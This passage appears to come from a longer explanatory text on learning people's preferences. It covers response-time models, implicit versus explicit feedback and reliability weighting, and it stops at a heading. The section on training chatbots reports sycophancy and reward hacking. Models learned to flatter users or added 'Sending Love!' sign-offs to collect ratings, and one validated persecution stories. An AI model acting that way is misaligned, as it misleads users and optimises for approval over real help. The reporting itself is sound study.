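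Web browsers require a shop to get a customer's permission before using their camera. The shop can record mouse movements without asking, and few customers would notice. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

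## Using the time a person takes to choose

Although a long look at one car may mean that the buyer likes it, a long pause before choosing between two cars usually means that the buyer finds them about equally good. Response time, the time a person takes to answer a comparison query, is therefore a clue to the strength of a preference, and a program can record it without asking anything extra. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people with stronger preferences chose faster between foods, and people nearly indifferent between two gambles took longer to decide.

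### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists explain this link with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between A and B as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, the difference in value between A and B, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches one at −a. If A is much better than B, the drift soon carries the evidence to +a. If their values are close, the evidence takes longer to reach a barrier and may reach either one first.

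The height of the barriers, a, represents caution. A cautious person waits for more evidence, and so answers more slowly but more consistently.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version in which the noise has a variance of 1 per second and the evidence starts midway between the barriers. If A is the better option, then

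chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to x when x is small and approaches 1 when x is large. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av. The second adds a prediction about time.

Now count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The mean choice is the chance of A minus the chance of B, which works out at tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean decision time cancels the tanh:

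mean choice / mean decision time = v / a

So the more consistent and the quicker the answers, the stronger the preference. If a = 1 and v is half the difference in the car buyer's points (4 for price, 2 for fuel, 1 for gearbox), the model predicts:

| Pair | v | Chooses the better car | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two cars 0.2 points apart | 0.1 | 55% | 0.100 | 0.997 s | 0.1 |
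| cheap petrol automatic, expensive electric manual | 1 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.762 s | 1 |
| two cars that differ only in price | 2 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.482 s | 2 |
| the best car and the worst | 3.5 | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.285 s | 3.5 |

The choices barely distinguish the last two rows. If the buyer answers each question ten times, there is an 83% chance that all 20 answers favour the better car, which makes the two preferences look equally strong. The average response times have a more than 95% chance of putting the two preferences in the right order. Even if the buyer answers each question only once, there is a 71% chance that the stronger preference gets the quicker answer.

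When two cars are nearly tied, the buyer's choices give more information about v than the response times do. A pair with v = 0.5 takes 0.92 seconds on average, hardly less than the 1.00 seconds for v = 0.1, but the buyer picks the better car 73% of the time when v is 0.5 and 55% when v is 0.1. If the model is right, then to estimate v equally precisely, a program that ignores response times needs about 78 times as many answers as one that uses them when v is 3.5, about 7 times as many when v is 2, and almost no more when v is 0.1.

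### Finding the best option within a time limit

Li and colleagues use the ratio in a program that has a fixed number of seconds to find a person's favourite option. In each round, the program asks a batch of comparison queries, estimates how much the person values each feature, and drops the options with the lowest estimated values. To make these estimates, it divides the average choice for each pair by the average decision time, then uses linear regression to find the feature weights that best fit the ratios. The decision times affect the estimates but not the rule for picking queries.

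Li and colleagues tested the program with three existing datasets. In one, 42 people chose between gambles that would each give them one of two foods. In another, 31 people said yes or no to 17 snacks, each compared ten times with the same reference snack. In the third, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's data and used the fitted model to simulate that person's answers to the program's questions. The program consistently found the favourite more often when it used response times as well as choices.

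They also tried a program that used only choices but concentrated on close pairs, where choices are most informative. It did worse than the choice-only program that didn't favour close pairs. One reason is that people answer close questions slowly, so fewer fit into the time limit. Another is that the close pairs aren't known in advance. A car dealer's program that picks questions by expected information gain could have the same problem if the buyer's patience depends on the time spent rather than the number of questions.

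These results are encouraging, but the simulated people obeyed the drift-diffusion model exactly. Real people contributed only realistic values for caution and strength of preference. The tests show that the method works if the model is right, but they don't check the model itself, which is the main thing in doubt.

### Tolerating errors in the predicted times

Averaging response times works best when a person answers the same question repeatedly, but most programs ask each question once. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead trains a model to predict the average time for any pair from the pair's features. However, errors in this prediction also distort the estimated strength of preference.

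Suppose two cars differ only in price, with a mean choice of 0.964 and a mean time of 0.482 seconds. The strength is then 0.964 / 0.482 = 2. If the time model predicts 0.434 seconds, which is 10% too low, the estimated strength is 0.964 / 0.434 = 2.22, an error of 11%.

Sawarni and colleagues correct this with a rough first estimate of the strength, which can come from the choices alone. For a = 1, they fit r, the strength of preference, by minimising the average of

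(choice − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where T is the observed time, t the predicted time and r₀ the rough estimate. For a single pair, the best r is

r = (mean choice − (mean time − t) × r₀) / t.

If the rough estimate is also 10% too low, at 1.8, this gives (0.964 − 0.048 × 1.8) / 0.434 = 2.02. The two 10% errors lead to an error of only about 1%, because the remaining error is proportional to their product. Statisticians call a loss function with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

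All the response times in their experiments were simulated too. The most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 human preferences between computer-generated images. A scoring model replaced the people, and its scores determined both the simulated choices and times. The new loss function gave clearly better estimates than either choices alone or the simple method without the correction.

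In a further simulation with 2,000 pairs, across different levels of caution, the new method reduced the squared error of the estimated strengths by 29–50% compared with using choices alone. It reduced regret, the value lost by picking whichever option the learned model ranks higher, by only 14–20%, and the simple method did almost as well. Much of the improvement was therefore in the distances between options, which an LP-tree or a CP-net doesn't store.

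### Using only the order of the times

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that among similar questions to the same person, a quicker answer means a stronger preference, so it doesn't need the drift-diffusion formulas. It puts comparisons into groups, for example by person, and ranks those in each group from the quickest answer to the slowest. If someone answers three questions in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the program looks for scores that make the chosen option's lead over the other largest for the first question and smallest for the third. An imaginary comparison with a lead of zero goes at the bottom of each ranking, so matching the ranking also requires the chosen option to score higher in every pair.

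When a group contains only one comparison, there are no other response times to compare, so the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. A program can therefore mix answers with and without usable times.

In their simulations, the program learned from 50 comparisons of options with 20 attributes each. The comparisons came from five groups with very different response speeds, as if five people had answered. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons, averaged over 100 runs. In the right-hand column, response times follow the strength of preference more closely than in the drift-diffusion model.

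| Use of times | Drift-diffusion times | Less noisy times |
|---|---|---|
| none, choices only | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| order within each group | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| order across all groups | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| shuffled times | 67.2% | 67.3% |

Kaufmann and colleagues report that the method needs only 61–83% of the data to match the choice-only model, but accuracy under the drift-diffusion model rose by just 1.4 percentage points. Comparing times across groups was much worse than ignoring them, because people who were simply fast appeared to have strong preferences.

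They then tried real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared pairs of chatbot answers. Four workers judged each pair, but the program learned from only one judgement per pair. The table shows the trained models' scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test of how well a model recognises good answers.

| Clue to strength of preference | Score |
|---|---|
| none, choices only | 52.6% |
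| response time | 47.2% |
| random order | 47.7% |
| worker's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| agreement among the four workers | 55.6% |

Adding real response times to the choices worked no better than adding random numbers, and both made the model worse than training on choices alone. On new pairs from MultiPref itself, adding response times improved on choices alone by 1.5 points, but random numbers helped nearly as much, so the gain came from a side effect of the training method.

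The recorded times are probably much of the problem. They include the time workers spent rating the answers in several categories and explaining their judgements. They also depended heavily on the length of the text (a correlation of 0.47 for the typical worker) and hardly at all on how much the four workers agreed (−0.08). Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05.

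This is the only one of the three papers to test whether real response times improve a learned model, and they didn't. A car site that shows two short lists of attributes and records one click would get much cleaner times, but it should test whether they improve its model before relying on them.

### Other reasons for a quick or slow answer

Reading can take longer than deciding. If the buyer needs five seconds to read about two cars, mean decision times of 0.48 and 1.00 seconds become response times of 5.48 and 6.00 seconds. Half a second's variation in reading time is enough to hide the difference. Li and colleagues found that their method did about as well when it wasn't given the amount to subtract from the response time. But their datasets were about food and snacks, and reading the question and pressing a key took well under a second on average. A program can make reading times more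 equal by always showing the same attributes in the same layout, and by comparing only questions in which the same number of attributes differ.

People differ widely in caution even in simple tasks. Among the 42 people who chose between food gambles, the fitted barriers ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. The mean decision time for an exact tie is a², so these people would average between half a second and six seconds on a tie. A rule that flags every decision longer than two seconds as a near-tie would miss nearly all the least cautious person's ties. It would also flag many of the most cautious person's clear preferences, since at v = 1 that person takes 2.4 seconds on average and picks the better option 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that using response times could introduce bias against people who respond slowly.

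Time pressure lowers the barriers. If a buyer with v = 1 is in a hurry and a falls from 1 to 0.5, the mean decision time drops from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds and the error rate rises from 12% to 27%. A program that still assumes a = 1 will use the ratio to estimate a preference twice as strong as the real one, even though the answers have become less reliable.

Habit also produces quick answers. Someone who has driven electric cars for ten years may click on the electric car before looking at the price. In the drift-diffusion model, this amounts to starting closer to one barrier, which the versions in these papers don't allow. Distraction slows answers, so a phone call during an easy question can make the two options look nearly tied.

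The three methods deal with these problems in different ways:

| Problem | Li and colleagues | Sawarni and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | treat it as constant for each person | limit the effect of small errors in estimating it | compare only texts of similar length |
| Distraction | remove extreme times from one dataset; suggest eye-tracking | cap very long times in part of the theory | use the order of times, so one huge value counts no more than a slightly slow one |
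| Caution | fit a barrier for each person | use one barrier for everyone, known or unknown | compare only one person's times with each other |
| Time pressure | keep the barrier fixed | keep the barrier fixed | can compare times within one session |
| Habit | start every decision midway | start every decision midway | assume that quicker means stronger |

Comparing times within a session helps only if the pressure lasts for the whole session. None of these measures would detect a buyer who answers quickly out of habit.

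### What times can add to a model without strengths

All three papers learn numerical scores, and none tests response times on LP-trees or CP-nets. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Jansen and colleagues that comes closer to a qualitative model. It collects comparisons of a fixed set of options and uses response times to record which preferences are stronger than others, but it assumes that the times reflect strength perfectly. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) applies response times to decisions with several criteria.

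The most straightforward use in a qualitative model is to weight comparisons. If answer i has its own error rate τᵢ, the likeliest tree is no longer the one with the fewest errors, but the one with the smallest total of

ln((1 − τᵢ) / τᵢ)

over the comparisons it gets wrong. Suppose half the questions are near-ties with v = 0.1, the other half have v = 2, and a = 1. An answer that takes a quarter of a second is then wrong 15% of the time and has a weight of 1.73. One that takes two seconds is wrong 42% of the time and has a weight of 0.31. Getting one quick comparison right is therefore worth getting five slow ones wrong. The greedy learner needs little change, because it can add up weights where it used to count comparisons.

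These weights show which pairs are difficult, but they can't identify individual mistakes. In this version of the drift-diffusion model, wrong answers to a question take as long on average as right ones. Earlier, the buyer sincerely chose an expensive electric automatic over a cheap electric manual, then mistakenly chose the manual over a cheap electric automatic. The cars in each pair are one point apart, so the times wouldn't help identify which answer was the mistake. The model's prediction also fits Boerstler and colleagues' finding that slower answers to the kidney questions were no more consistent.

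The program can also use decision times to flag possible near-ties, which a tree otherwise treats like any other pair. It could then show both cars instead of only the one the tree ranks higher. Decision times hardly differ between v = 0.1 and v = 0.5, so a slow answer is weaker evidence for a near-tie than a quick answer is against one. The program should therefore treat a flagged pair as only possibly close and keep the stated preference in the model.

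Repeating the question that took longest to answer may barely reduce the error rate. With v = 0.1, a majority of three independent answers is wrong 43% of the time, compared with 45% for one answer. With v = 0.5, repetition reduces the error rate from 27% to 18%. With v = 2, one answer is already right 98% of the time. Repeating a question that was answered slowly is worthwhile mainly when other parts of the model depend on the answer, as in a binary search for a missing parent. If the answer affects only which of two similar cars ranks first, the buyer will probably be content with either.

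Response times might even help to show whether an LP-tree suits the buyer at all. Consider two questions in which the cars differ in price and fuel but have the same gearbox:

- cheap electric automatic or expensive petrol automatic?
- cheap petrol automatic or expensive electric automatic?

A buyer who decides by price alone whenever the prices differ should make both choices equally quickly. A buyer who weighs up the points should take about three times as long over the second (0.92 seconds against 0.29), because price and fuel favour different cars. Both buyers will usually choose the cheap car each time, so we could rarely tell them apart by their choices alone.

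## Deciding when to ask, when to observe and how to combine the two

The dealer's program can now draw comparisons from answers, clicks, purchases and several kinds of timing. Clicks are plentiful and can be collected without asking questions. The program can rely on them alone if their errors are random, because random errors cancel out as data accumulate. A bias doesn't cancel out, so collecting more clicks only increases the confidence the program assigns to a biased result.

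### What each kind of data costs and covers

| | Explicit data | Implicit data |
|---|---|---|
| Effort for the person | about 22 seconds per question in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study | none |
| Quantity | a few dozen answers per shopper at most | every click, visit and purchase |
| Who supplies it | people willing to answer | all users, but the heaviest ones most |
| Errors that average out | slips and lapses of attention | stray clicks and interruptions |
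| Biases that don't | wording, misunderstood terms, wanting to look good | position bias, flattering photos, curiosity, stock |
| Options never shown | a question can describe them | no information |
| Consent | people know that they are answering | people may not know that anyone is recording them |
| Manipulation | each false answer takes effort | a script can fake thousands of clicks |

Some of the clearest figures on how seldom people rate anything come from chatbots. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted heart reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues,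 2025) used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Study | Ratings | Reactions in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, about 36,000 turns | thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns | positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns |
| Hong and colleagues, 40,000 sessions | 65 dislikes | 10,337 repeated and 4,773 rephrased questions |
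| Han and colleagues | hearts on about 0.1% of messages | – |
| Jin and colleagues | – | 26.5% of users' messages were new attempts with feedback, 1.25% were praise |

None of these figures is a share of people. Developers at Google rated something in about 120 conversations, so at most a third of the 372 developers ever used the buttons.

The occasions when people react aren't typical either. Hearts are especially common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the chatbot. Among the developers, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, perhaps because a complaint, unlike a thank-you, can get you a better answer.

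Users' reactions during ordinary use are more common but harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues point out that someone may share an answer because they like it or to complain about it. Nam and colleagues found that their automatic labels of positive, neutral and negative tone matched people's judgements 75% of the time.

Requiring consent can reduce the advantage implicit data have in quantity. Hong and colleagues used logs only from people who had joined a voluntary programme. This is better practice than recording everyone, but volunteers may differ from other people, so implicit data gathered this way have some of the selection problem that ratings have.

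### Impulse and considered judgement

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the assumption behind most uses of implicit data, that people do what they want to do. They give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

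Their model splits a person who is scrolling through posts or videos into an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. If the person visits at all, then

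expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value of the visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that the considered side wanted. The second covers those that the person went on consuming afterwards, each of which costs W and brings nothing. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
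|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| holds the person's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| harder still to put down | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third. It would conclude that the person prefers both to the starting point, although they would rank the third below it. If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the person, who then stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

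In the model, a person's considered side decides whether to visit. Whether people come back is therefore better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. This evidence is still coarse, because people keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything to them.

The model treats the considered side's wishes as the person's real preferences, which not everyone would accept. A buyer may tell the dealer that fuel economy matters most because it sounds responsible, and then spend every visit looking at sports cars. Clicking takes time, and a purchase costs thousands of pounds, while answering a question takes almost no effort. People also can't always explain what attracts them. Someone who spends an evening watching silly videos may simply enjoy them, and it isn't obvious that a program should favour the part of them that would rather have read a book.

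The best argument for asking people instead of observing them is that they regret some of what they do. If people only did what they enjoyed, keeping them away from social media should make them less happy. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which it didn't, and in which some people even seemed happier. These experiments show that some behaviour is a poor guide to preference, but they don't show that people's answers are a good guide.

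I think the dispute is partly about the wrong distinction.

Explicit data can be impulsive too. Hong and colleagues note that people press a dislike button as an immediate reaction to an answer that annoys them. Buying a car produces implicit data, but may take weeks of thought. A program learns more about someone's considered preferences from how much time or money they put into a choice, and whether they later stood by it, than from whether the data is explicit or implicit.

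### The same tweets ranked two ways

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour and answers on the same material in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. The first was the top ten tweets Twitter would have shown the person, ranked by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet, retweeting it or lingering on it for two minutes. The second was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

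Overall, people rated the tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. The tweets it selected were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Participants who answered mainly to look good would probably have rejected both kinds of attack, so the result is some evidence that the answers were sincere, and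 it also shows that sincere answers can favour one-sided content.

According to Milli and colleagues, a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Favouring one's own group may therefore be an impulse in one area and a considered preference in another.

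An important limit of the Twitter result is that about half of the re-ranked tweets had already been selected based on engagement, so people who would have welcomed polite tweets from the other side may have had few to choose from. Answering questions about 20 tweets in a row may also have tired people.

### When people know that their clicks count

People who know that a program learns from their clicks may click differently. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the program would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing new. The player picked songs at random for everyone,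 so any difference between the groups can't be due to the songs.

People who thought likes mattered liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The researchers had also promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

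People doing what they thought the researchers wanted could explain some of this. But the people who heard about listening time gave three fewer likes and dislikes than the third group, although their instructions never mentioned likes. They seem to have worked out for themselves that likes now mattered less.

Nearly half of the participants also said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked because they didn't want to see too many similar ones. Applying the rule "click over skipped above" would wrongly rank those songs and videos below the ones they clicked.

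The effect isn't always harmful. Someone who presses "like" to teach the program is in effect answering a question, and may do so more carefully than someone who clicks out of habit. But the same click can mean different things before and after a shop explains its system, so a dealer who adds the line "we use your clicks to choose which cars to show you" should measure again how reliable the clicks are.

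### Training chatbots on ratings

Chatbot companies have tried most of these sources on a large scale. The traditional source is paid annotators, who read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model, a program that scores answers, learns from their choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to get higher scores. The annotators work carefully and follow guidelines, but they judge answers to other people's questions. Jin and colleagues object that these choices reflect the annotators' opinions rather than real users' goals.

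Han and colleagues added users' heart reactions to this mixture. They trained a model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and gave the model's score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

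The chatbot also became bubblier, and with too much weight on hearts it began to end its answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often left a heart as they closed a friendly conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to collect one. The model that predicted hearts had looked excellent in an earlier test. Across ten previous versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the test couldn't show what would happen once hearts became the target.

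OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

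OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so these ratings may not have been the only cause.

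Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results, and later described this as the wrong call. Part of the problem was that the user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will score well on those ratings.

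Evidence from another chatbot suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that people seemed to send word for word. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average.

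Some people who sent the chatbot's messages later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Their regret fits the idea that a quick rating reflects how an answer feels at the time. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may really want to defer to a chatbot. Paid comparisons don't necessarily solve this, since even a reward model trained to give helpful, honest and harmless answers higher scores sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher.

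### Learning from what people write next

A follow-up message can reveal more than a thumbs down because it often explains what was wrong. For example, someone who asked for a yes or no and got a paragraph might reply that they had asked for only yes or no. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses such replies directly to train the model. It compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer with and without the reply in context, and trains the model away from words that the reply makes less likely.

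Jin and colleagues turn users' complaints about answers into comparisons. A language model rewrites the answer to address the complaint, and the program records that the user prefers the new version to the old one. Models trained this way followed instructions and matched individual users' preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tested. However, the user never saw the new version, so the researchers are assuming that the user would prefer it. They discard rewrites that score worse than the original, and they found this kind of filtering essential.

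Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report less favourable results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Training on answers that took account of complaints helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones. They also found that people sometimes praised a chatbot for giving harmful answers that it should have refused to give, so a program that rewarded all praise would reward those answers too.

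One of their comparisons suggests that the results were mixed because the value of a complaint depends heavily on whether the model judging the answers has information about what the user wanted. They had a strong language model write two new answers to questions that had led to complaints, one using the complaint and one from scratch. In one of their two datasets, a reward model that could see the complaint preferred the answer that used it 48% of the time, compared with 19% for a reward model that couldn't see the complaint.

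Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, make this their main argument. They took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of mistake in every version. They then asked two language models to improve the resulting 2,000 answers, with and without simulated feedback. They did the same with 1,000 answers from real conversations, using the users' own complaints. A third model judged whether each revision fixed the problem:

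| Data | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted mistakes | large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| planted mistakes | small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| real complaints | large | 70% | 89% |
| real complaints | small | 26% | 53% |

They then took the real cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a judge to choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The judge picked the successful revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

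The results for planted mistakes are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong and human checkers agreed well with the automated judge. The results for real complaints are weaker. The judge assessed whether a revision did what the user had requested, which favours the model that was given the request, and human checkers agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict.

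The feedback that the researchers discarded may be the most useful part of these data for learning one person's preferences. They kept only the 47.9% that would apply to anyone asking the same question. Their example of discarded feedback is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A program can learn a lot from that about what to cook for this person, though nothing about pasta recipes in general.

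### Weighting each source by its reliability

To combine answers with clicks, a program needs to know how much each is worth. Suppose it has no idea which of two cars a buyer prefers, and a source that is right with probability r favours the first car. The odds on the first car are now r to 1 − r. If another source with independent errors agrees, the program multiplies the two sets of odds, or equivalently adds their logarithms. Each comparison should therefore have a weight of

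ln(r / (1 − r)).

This is the formula that earlier turned response times into weights, with r in place of 1 − τ.

If answers are 85% reliable and clicks 65%, their weights are 1.73 and 0.62. Three independent clicks have a total weight of 1.86, so they just outweigh one answer. Both reliabilities are plausible, since Clayton and colleagues' surveys implied that about 15% of answers are wrong, and mouse and gaze data predicted 64% of choices correctly in the study that used them. A source that does no better than guessing gets a weight of zero.

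A shop can measure the reliability of its own clicks:

1. Draw a random sample of the comparisons that the program has inferred from clicks.
2. Ask the same customers about the same pairs, with the options in random order and no hint of what they clicked.
3. Repeat some of the questions later to estimate how reliable the answers are.
4. Calculate r for the clicks, and weight every click comparison accordingly.

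The last step needs a correction, because errors in the answers make the clicks look worse than they are. If the answers are right with probability c and the errors are independent, then

agreement = rc + (1 − r)(1 − c), so r = (agreement + c − 1) / (2c − 1).

Suppose clicks agree with answers 60.5% of the time and the answers are 85% reliable. Then the reliability of the clicks is r = (0.605 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.7 = 65%. Without the correction, the program would give each click a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.62.

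The measurement takes more answers than one person will give. With 100 pairs, r could be between 51% and 79% given the margin of error, which corresponds to a weight between 0.05 and 1.31. With 1,000 pairs, the range for r narrows to between 61% and 69%. A shop therefore has to pool many customers' answers. The result is an average, which may not suit a particular buyer.

### Why the weights fail when clicks share a bias

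Adding weights assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the car buyer wants a cheap car but can't resist opening listings for expensive ones. Half of the click comparisons concern fuel and are right 90% of the time, while the other half concern price and are right only 40% of the time. Overall reliability is 65%, so the program gives every click a weight of 0.62.

The buyer has also answered ten questions about price and chose the cheaper car in nine, which gives a low price a lead of eight answers, worth 8 × 1.73 = 13.9. Of every 100 clicks about price, 60 favour a high price and 40 favour a low one, a lead of 20 clicks worth 12.4. After 100 clicks the program still correctly infers that the buyer prefers cheaper cars. After 200 the clicks are worth 24.8, and it wrongly infers that the buyer prefers expensive ones. The result changes only because there are more clicks, since the answers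 are the same and the clicks are no less reliable than before.

Measuring reliability separately for each attribute would reveal the problem. Clicks about fuel would get a weight of 2.20 and clicks about price a weight of −0.41, so opening an expensive listing would count slightly in favour of a cheap car. Setting negative weights to zero is probably safer, since the buyer's curiosity may not last.

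Repeated clicks on the same pair cause a similar problem. If ten clicks favour one car over another and all have the same cause, such as a good photo, they provide no more information than one click. A program that adds up their weights gets a total of 6.2 and assigns the preference a probability of 99.8%, when it should assign 65%. A single contrary answer should outweigh all ten clicks. A simple precaution is to count each pair once per visit and cap the total weight clicks can have on any attribute at that of a few answers.

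### Letting behaviour choose the questions

In another design, the program learns only from the buyer's answers and uses clicks and other behaviour to detect where the model may be wrong. When the buyer does something that the model didn't predict, the program asks about it. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm works in much the same way, since it searches for a missing parent when a choice contradicts the CP-net.

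Most surprising clicks will be false alarms. Suppose the model gets 10% of pairs wrong and clicks are 65% reliable. A click contradicts the model either because the model is right and the click is wrong (0.9 × 0.35 = 31.5% of clicks) or because the model is wrong and the click is right (0.1 × 0.65 = 6.5%). The model is therefore wrong in 6.5 / 38 = 17% of these cases. The program can improve on that by waiting for more evidence before it asks:

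| What leads to the question | Chance that the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| nothing, the program picks a pair at random | 10% |
| one click that contradicts the model | 17% |
| one choice that is 85% reliable, perhaps a purchase | 39% |
| three independent clicks that contradict the model on the same point | 42% |

One answer may not be enough to tell whether the model is wrong. If a single click led to the question and the buyer's answer also contradicts the model, the chance that the model is wrong rises from 17% to 54%. A second answer that contradicts the model, preferably about a neighbouring pair, raises it to 87%.

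With this design, a shared bias wastes questions instead of corrupting the model. When the curious buyer opens a third sports car, the program asks whether they would pay more for one. The buyer says no, and the program stops treating those clicks as surprising. Answering takes about 20 seconds, and the program doesn't ask again however many more sports cars the buyer looks at.

The program should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. If it is only deciding which car to list first, a mistake makes the buyer scroll a little further, so the program can wait for more clicks. Before it reserves a car for the buyer, it should ask about any doubt that could change which car it picks.

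Behaviour can't reveal every mistake, though. If the program has wrongly inferred that the buyer would never consider a petrol car, it will show only electric ones, so the buyer's clicks can't correct the error. The program therefore has to reserve a few questions for cars it hasn't shown, or occasionally include a petrol car in the list and see whether the buyer opens it.

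## Testing the model and letting the person correct it

Whatever data a program learns from, it has to test whether its model predicts choices it hasn't seen. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on comparisons that weren't used to fit the model.

One buyer's answers give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. If the buyer answers 40 questions and the program sets 12 aside for testing, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Cross-validation, which the Renault test used, holds out a different tenth of the answers each time, so the model is tested on all 40 and the margin shrinks to about 12 points. The program has to hold out repeated answers to the same question together, or the training data will already contain the answer the model is supposed to predict.

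When two models are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree can show which model is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 10 of 100 pairs and one model is right on seven of those 10. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

### Correct, wrong and undecided pairs

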